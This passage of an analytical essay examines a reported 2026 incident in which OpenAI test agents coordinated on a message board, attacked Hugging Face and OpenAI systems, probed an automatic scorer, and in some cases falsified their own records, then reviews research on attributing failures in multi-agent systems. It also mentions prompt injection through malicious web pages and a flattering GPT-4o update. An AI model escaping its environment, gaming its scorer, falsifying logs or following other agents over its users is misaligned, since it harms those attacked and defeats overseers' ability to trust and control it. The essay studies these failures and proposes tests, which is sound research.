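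Perrow used his theory to argue for redesigning or abandoning dangerous technologies, but the Foundation for American Innovation uses it to argue that we should expect incidents like July's, and even welcome them. Its example is the Morris worm, a program that a Cornell student released in November 1988 to measure the size of the internet. A bug made it spread out of control, and within hours it had reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network.

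The worm was an accident that exposed weaknesses before anyone exploited them on purpose. It led to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team, which began with four part-time workers. The essay calls for similar groups for AI agents and warns against reflexively banning types of experiment.

Perrow did consider that a society might accept accidents because a redesign would cost more, although the essay claims he did not. His scheme tolerates technologies that have little potential for catastrophe or whose alternatives are expensive. His policy advice therefore allows for the essay's conclusion, but only after someone has estimated how bad the worst accident could be and how much it would cost to avoid. The essay estimates neither for AI agents.

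Whether to accept such incidents depends heavily on the worst case, as an invented example shows. Suppose five happen every year and each costs $10 million, for a total of $50 million. Accepting them may be sensible if testing the agents is worth more than that. But if one incident in 1,000 caused a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, catastrophes would add an average of $5 billion a year, a hundred times as much. The claim that accidents are inevitable fits both cases, so it isn't enough to decide whether to accept them.

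Perrow's theory is more useful as design advice. If complexity and coupling cause such accidents, engineers should look for unnecessary connections. Thousands of supposedly separate agents shared one internal service, and giving each agent its own copy would have removed that connection. OpenAI has since removed the service from the environment where these agents run and is isolating, restricting or replacing other services. Perrow recommended this kind of decoupling in his later work, and it didn't require OpenAI to give up testing.

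Perrow would probably worry more about OpenAI's plan to add overlapping monitors and automatic shutdowns. His followers could predict that some of the next serious incidents will start in one of these safeguards or spread through it. Investigators could check this prediction if someone lists the safeguards in advance.

Better response capacity would not have helped Hugging Face much, because it had cut the agents off by 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected the two investigations. Faster contact between the companies might have helped OpenAI, because the agents were still attacking its systems on 19 July.

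The Cloud Security Alliance describes a problem that would be easier to fix. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker. AI companies could vet emergency teams in advance and run a drill to check that the filters don't block them.

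### Earlier predictions of normal AI accidents

Researchers had applied Perrow's theory to AI years before the 2026 incident. *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (Maas, 2018) argues that AI systems are prone to normal accidents and draws lessons for governing their deployment. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) combines normal accident theory with high reliability theory and ideas from AI safety. It draws attention to properties of the whole system, such as how tightly coupled it is and whether people can notice and correct a fault in time.

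Neither work predicted how often accidents would happen or which systems would have them first, so the July incident could not have contradicted either.

Researchers could still test Williams and Yampolskiy's properties by rating several AI companies' test environments on them, then counting escapes over the following year. If the environments with the worst ratings had no more escapes than the rest, after allowing for the number and capability of the agents, the ratings would be a poor guide to the risk of escape.

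### What the outside investigators could establish

Williams and Yampolskiy advised people to look at the properties of systems near accidents instead of seeking a root cause, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants root-cause investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep a record of agents' misconduct, and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. On 30 September, its president repeated to a Senate subcommittee the case for reliable facts about such behaviour (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

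METR's questions about training are the most important part of the proposal:

- Did particular training runs reinforce the misconduct?
- Did it emerge suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the company's planned remedies deal with its causes?

To answer them, investigators would need to run the models themselves and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally they would also remove parts of the data, retrain the model and see what changed. Retraining a model without some of its data is an experiment, which is better evidence than a diagram of causes drawn afterwards. "Root cause" is an unfortunate name for what this finds, though, because any accident has many causes without which it would not have happened.

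METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out a much narrower investigation. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and most of the messages from the main board. From these they could establish who wrote what, in roughly what order, and what reasons the agents gave.

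OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the answers but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. If this finding is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

The evidence had gaps. At least 7% of the agents had falsified parts of their own records, although Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says the falsifications the investigators found were all obvious tests. He adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found that the model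 often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI's limits on the outside investigation matter more. Wijk and colleagues could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, the incidents during training in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards or its planned remedies. OpenAI did ask them to consider whether the ExploitGym tasks had contributed. Because the investigation covered the tasks but not the training, we can't use it to judge which contributed more.

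A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wants companies to give investigators the same access and independence as the NTSB, or be required to by law. Another LessWrong post, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, complains that OpenAI's report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and treats the problem as mostly ordinary. No fuller investigation has appeared yet. METR published a long report on 5 November, but it concerns Anthropic's research and is separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

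### Whether impossible tasks started it

Wijk and colleagues report that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given, by mistake, a task that was impossible because the target program could not be broken into in the required way. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The first message in May also came from an agent that needed a file it could not reach.

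This is only a correlation, and the time an agent spends working may matter as much as whether its task is impossible. An agent with a solvable task can finish and stop, so it has less time to come across a message board. OpenAI also found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to use the board.

The 198 tasks are also an unreliable guide to which tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible, which would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so models may have "solved" some impossible tasks in unintended ways.

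A rerun could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would take tasks known to be impossible and make a repaired version of each that is hard but solvable. This seems feasible, since the agents built repaired versions of many targets in July. The researchers would then randomly give each agent one version or the other, with the same instructions, in a sealed copy of the July environment.

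Each agent would work alone, because if it had access to a message board, the researchers could not tell whether it had started the conduct or copied it. Agents that finished early would receive another solvable task, so that both groups worked for the same length of time. The researchers would decide beforehand what counts as starting the conduct, such as the first attempt to leave a message for another agent or to reach a forbidden system.

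The claim would be well supported if agents with impossible tasks did this far more often. If both groups did it about equally often, running time or training would be a better explanation. Researchers could also give some agents impossible tasks and let them report that the tasks are impossible, which would give an early indication of whether OpenAI's plan to reward models for stopping safely is likely to work.

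Even a clear result would not explain why so many agents followed the ones that started the attack. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined in. Fixing the tasks might prevent the first message, but the models could still obey a message from a human attacker.

The main obstacle is that researchers can't access the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI has since locked it away, even from its own researchers, and Wijk and colleagues could not query it. Researchers could start with GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other 5%, but its good behavior would be only weak evidence about the internal model. OpenAI could instead unlock the internal model for this one experiment and run it in sealed conditions, with outsiders choosing the tasks and counting the results.

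## Tests of causal claims in failures of multi-agent AI systems

When a team of AI agents fails at a task, a developer who has kept the log can restore the program to its state before any step, change that step, and let the agents carry on. Nobody can rerun the Three Mile Island accident with a relief valve that closes to see whether the core survives. The most informative experiment on the Hugging Face incident would need a model that OpenAI has not made available. But researchers can already run such experiments on ordinary failures, in which several agents built on language models work together on a task and get it wrong.

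### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a step whose correction turns a failed run into a success, which makes the error a but-for cause of the failure. When a run contains several decisive errors, they blame the earliest.

The formal definition assumes that the steps after the correction are also adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this removes every later mistake too, so correcting the first mistake would nearly always make the run succeed. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead lets the run continue after the correction, a procedure researchers can carry out.

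Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems and had three experts read the logs and label the cause of each failure, which took about 84 hours. The study did not test these labels experimentally. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. The guidelines required them to blame a single agent even if no agent had made an obvious mistake, so the labels can't show whether a failure had one decisive error, several or none.

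The researchers then tested whether language models, mainly GPT-4o, could identify from the logs which agent and which step caused each failure. The best method for agents matched the experts in 53.5% of cases, against about 21% for guessing. The best method for steps matched them in only 14.2%, against about 12% for guessing. The models did better when their answers were aggregated across failures. In the one hand-designed system, all three methods identified the agent that the experts blamed most often, which is useful for deciding which agent to improve.

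### Two agents and a truth table

Suppose a company uses one agent to read invoices and another to approve payments. The first agent misreads a €1,000 invoice as €10,000, the second skips its check against the order, and the company overpays. Avoiding either error would have prevented the overpayment.

If one agent enters the wrong amount for a payment and a second enters the wrong account number, either error alone is enough to make the payment wrong. Sometimes only one of two errors matters, for example if the second agent instead misspells a note that nobody reads.

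| First agent errs | Second agent errs | Harm needs both errors | Either error suffices | Only the first error matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| Yes | No | Fine | Failure | Failure |
| No | Yes | Fine | Failure | Fine |
| Yes | Yes | Failure | Failure | Failure |

The log shows only the bottom row, which is the same in all three cases. Reruns fill in the others.

If the harm requires both errors, correcting either one prevents it, so both are decisive, and naming the earlier one as the decisive step is only a convention. The company might reasonably prefer to fix the later one if that is cheaper or would catch more mistakes. If either error is enough to cause the harm, preventing it requires correcting both. No single step is then decisive, and neither error is a but-for cause, although the payment plainly failed because of them.

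An analyst who calls the overpayment systemic, meaning that neither the reader's error nor the approver's would have caused it alone, has therefore made a falsifiable claim. The claim is false if the company still overpays after someone corrects only the reader or only the approver. But the analyst has to say beforehand what "systemic" means. Someone who also uses the word when either error alone would have been enough has made a weaker claim, which only the last column can refute.

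The rerun has to keep the other agent's error fixed. If either error alone is enough to make the payment fail, a researcher might correct the amount but let the second agent start afresh. The second agent may then enter the right account number, and the payment would go through. This would wrongly suggest that correcting the amount was enough to prevent the failure.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method for dividing the blame for a failure among an agent's steps. The method averages each step's effect over every combination of other steps that a researcher could keep or let the agent redo. In an artificial example where the harm required two errors, the errors received almost equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. The same calculation would also give equal shares to two errors that could each cause the harm alone, so a developer who saw only the shares could not tell whether fixing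 one error would prevent the harm.

### What replays have found so far

In newer collections of failures, causal claims rest on firmer evidence than experts' opinions. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs that succeeds the 2025 dataset. Its makers inserted an error into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. Every failure in the collection therefore has a decisive error, so it can't be used to measure how often natural failures lack one.

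Inserted errors can also be too easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained to look for inserted errors by reading one step's reasoning at a time. The classifier found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the systems, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of runs from one of them. In that system, the faulty step was nearly always the last one with recorded reasoning, so a program could find it from its position, without analyzing the failure.

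*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a diagnosis without labels, by testing whether acting on it fixes the failure. In the test, a single agent does office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds or handling product recalls. After a failure, another model reads the log, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. Five times, the program restores the shop to its state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It also runs five continuations with the agent's original action, as a placebo, and subtracts their success rate from that of the runs with the replacement, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway.

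The highest-scoring of 13 recent models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by an average of 51.3 percentage points across 62 failures, though the differences between models were too small for a reliable ranking. Many of these failures evidently had a step where one change could make the run succeed. All 13 models left the same five failures unrepaired. Those five may each have had two errors, either of which was enough to make the run fail, or the models may have missed the right step. Trying pairs of replacements would help distinguish these explanations.

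The way Canale and Soulis selected failures probably favours simple causes. They kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely recovered in the placebo runs. Failures caused by the rare coincidences that interested Perrow would usually not happen again on a second attempt, so the test excludes most of them.

The study also tested five models without hindsight, having them supervise runs as they happened and decide before each irreversible action whether to replace it. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures in finished runs but the worst at preventing them as a live supervisor, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs.

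*VERSE* (2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to Perrow's concern with combinations of faults. Researchers inserted one fault at a time into 297 successful runs, producing 3,868 altered runs, of which 35.7% failed. When they inserted two faults at once, 81.0% failed. If each fault independently had a 35.7% chance of causing failure, two would cause it about 59% of the time (1 − 0.643²), so the faults appear to have made each other more harmful.

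But one kind of fault caused failure in 0.4% of runs and another in 99.2%. If the pairs happened to contain more dangerous faults, each causing failure in 56% of runs on average, they would cause failure about 81% of the time without any interaction. A fair test would compare each pair with the same two faults inserted separately. If pairs caused failure no more often than the separate results predict, that would count against the idea that interactions make these systems fail.

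### How many runs a fair test needs

A single rerun proves little, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Shah notes that the responses of models running on shared servers vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Researchers therefore have to compare failure rates across many reruns.

Suppose a team of agents fails in 20% of runs and a developer hopes that a new instruction will cut this to 10%. The number of runs needed with the instruction, and again without it, is about

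n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The developer therefore needs roughly 200 runs in each arm. Detecting a fall from 90% to 20% would take only about ten. The runs should also cover many tasks, because 200 repetitions of one task would show only that the instruction helps with that task.

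Detecting an interaction takes more runs. To show that the first agent's error does more harm when the second agent also errs, researchers have to compare all four rows of the truth table. If the failure rates are again between 10% and 20%, and the second agent's error changes the effect of the first agent's error by ten percentage points, they need about 400 runs per row, or 1,600 altogether. A developer can pay for that many, whereas Wolf had only 70 refineries to compare.

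### Failure categories and the fixes tried

Correcting a step in one run repairs only that run, so to improve later runs a developer has to change something lasting, such as the agents' roles, their instructions or the order in which they work. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, citing Perrow for the idea that an organisation of capable individuals can still fail because of its structure. They studied seven widely used systems and sorted the failures into 14 kinds, in three groups.

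| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | About 44% | An agent keeps repeating a step |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | An agent guesses instead of asking for clarification |
| Checking the result | About 24% | An agent approves work without testing it properly |

The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 after refining the definitions together, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A language model doing the same task reached 0.77 against the experts, and agreement was 0.79 on systems and tasks not used to build the categories. This is much better than the weak to moderate agreement Hulme and colleagues found among accident analysts, but choosing from 14 labels is easier than listing causes from scratch. Agreement on a label also doesn't show that the labelled behaviour caused the failure.

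Cemri and colleagues tried two kinds of fix on ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company. On one set of 32 programming tasks, clearer role instructions raised the number of successes from 8 (25.0%) to 11 (34.4%). Rearranging the team so that work went back for revision until it passed review raised the number to 13 (40.6%). Even if the new arrangement solved five extra tasks and spoiled none, chance alone would make all five changes go the same way about 6% of the time.

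On a second system, which solves maths problems, better instructions raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%. A new arrangement of agents reached only 85.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The same arrangement did help with a different underlying model.

A developer can make both fixes and use the success rate to check whether they worked. But an improvement doesn't prove that the old design caused the failures, because an extra round of review may catch mistakes that come from the underlying model.

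Later researchers have extended the categories. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers 3,211 failed runs and 26 detailed labels. Random samples of 50 runs included every broad category but, on average, only about 81% of the detailed labels. Samples of 500 runs included about 95%. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that serve different people and keep information private. Some of their failures are missing from the list by Cemri and colleagues, and some types of failure on that list can't occur among these agents. A list of failures from one kind of system may therefore fit another kind poorly.

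Counting labels also brings back the problem of studying only disasters. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the categories by Cemri and colleagues only to failed runs. Two annotations matched exactly on the main label 87.5% of the time. But if agents ignored one another just as often in successful runs, this would be a poor explanation of the failures.

Predicting the kind of failure would be a stronger test. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that researchers can predict which failures a team is prone to from how its agents are set up to work together. The paper matches three cases to the categories, but one doesn't fit any of them cleanly. The suggestion is still falsifiable if researchers publish their predictions before running the agents.

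### An incident framework and what it can test

Most task failures are harmless, but investigators of harmful incidents need a way to decide what to rerun. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes three types of cause. System factors are fixed features of the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors belong to the situation, such as an unclear task or a web page with hidden malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Investigators would need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools.

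The three types of factor don't rule anything out, since almost any incident will involve all of them. Ezell and colleagues accept that one factor may belong to two types, and they advise choosing whichever type helps most in finding a remedy. That advice is sensible because the framework is a method rather than a theory.

Investigators can test the specific hypotheses they reach with a systemic accident model. If they suspect that a malicious web page made an agent leak private data, they can check the log to see whether the agent opened the page before the leak. They can then remove the malicious text and rerun the agent. If it leaks the data just as often, the hypothesis is wrong. If it stops leaking the data, there are at least two definite fixes. The developer can filter what the agent reads, and the company using the agent can block known malicious sites.

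Ezell and colleagues also describe a case that looks like an interaction. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company suggested that several changes, which "had looked beneficial individually", might have caused this in combination. OpenAI could test this by training a version of the model with each combination of changes and measuring how much each version flatters. Three changes would require eight versions. If one change by itself produced all the flattery, the explanation would be wrong. Few outsiders could run this test, because they would need OpenAI's data and a great deal of computing power.

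### The case for systems safety in AI

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that good scores on tests of accuracy, fairness or alignment don't establish that a whole system is safe. Such scores are properties of one component, and the system also includes the people who choose its goals, approve it and use it. AUC, the area under the curve, is a common measure of model performance.

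The argument that a good score is not enough for safety rules out very little, because a safe system with a good score would not refute it. A stronger claim would be that, among companies whose models score equally well, those with poor safety organisation have more incidents. Researchers could test this by rating each company's safety organisation before counting its incidents.

Kroll and colleagues make a historical claim that evidence could contradict. They say it is a misconception that disasters such as Three Mile Island and Bhopal were unforeseeable, and that people knew the risks but did not act on them. Michelson's report supports this for Three Mile Island. The Moerdijk explosion fits less well, because nobody at Shell had thought the reaction possible, although the incident at Nanhai should have made them question this. Kroll and colleagues also cite Perrow for the idea that designers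 who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system. The two positions are consistent only if the people who knew of the danger usually could not change the design. Investigators could check this case by case.

One AI example used to argue for looking beyond individual components is weak evidence for doing so. An American healthcare model estimated how ill patients were from their past healthcare costs. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because less money was spent on their care for the same conditions. Social inequality explains why costs were misleading, but the fix may lie in one component. A developer could retrain the model to predict illness directly and check whether it still underestimates Black patients' needs.

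The paper's remedies are mostly organisational, such as senior staff dedicated to safety, rewards for persistent critics, honest reviews after near misses, and records of who is responsible for what. A chief executive could introduce any of these. But Kroll and colleagues say such steps can only improve safety, never solve it, so a later accident would not show that they had failed. A company could choose its own measure of success in advance, such as the share of staff warnings that lead to a change within a month. An effect on incidents would be hard to show, because even a large company has far fewer than 200 comparable teams for each arm of a trial.

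### Where reruns stop

Many investigators can't get what they need to repeat a run. Cemri and colleagues left out closed commercial systems because they had no records of those systems' agents' steps. Companies can also withhold or retire the model, and a substitute may behave differently. According to Canale and Soulis, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) shows that people and programs attribute failures more accurately when they have complete records and a reproducible environment. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep such records and give them to investigators on request.

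The surroundings may also have changed. A web page the agent read may be gone, and nobody can unsend an email or safely repeat a real payment. Canale and Soulis avoid these problems by using a simulated shop and checking that each replay reproduces every earlier observation exactly. Shah also uses simulated tools. But a simulation contains only the behaviour its maker thought of, so it may leave out the unforeseen interaction that caused the failure.

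Some failures come from faults in the test or the computing environment rather than from the agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out these faults before blaming an agent. If the scorer is broken, for example, a rerun that uses it will fail again whatever the agents do.

Organisational causes are the hardest to test by rerunning events. In the Hugging Face incident, repeating the agents' work could show whether impossible tasks started the trouble, but not whether staff with clearer authority would have stopped the test in June. *POIROT* (2026) treats people as components that can be at fault. In one of its scenarios, a parent presses a medical team to hold more therapy sessions than the team's protocol allows. The scenario can show how the agents respond to pressure, but not why real people apply it. A company could test its own staff more directly by hiding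 a past alarm among a week of routine ones and counting how many people stop the test.
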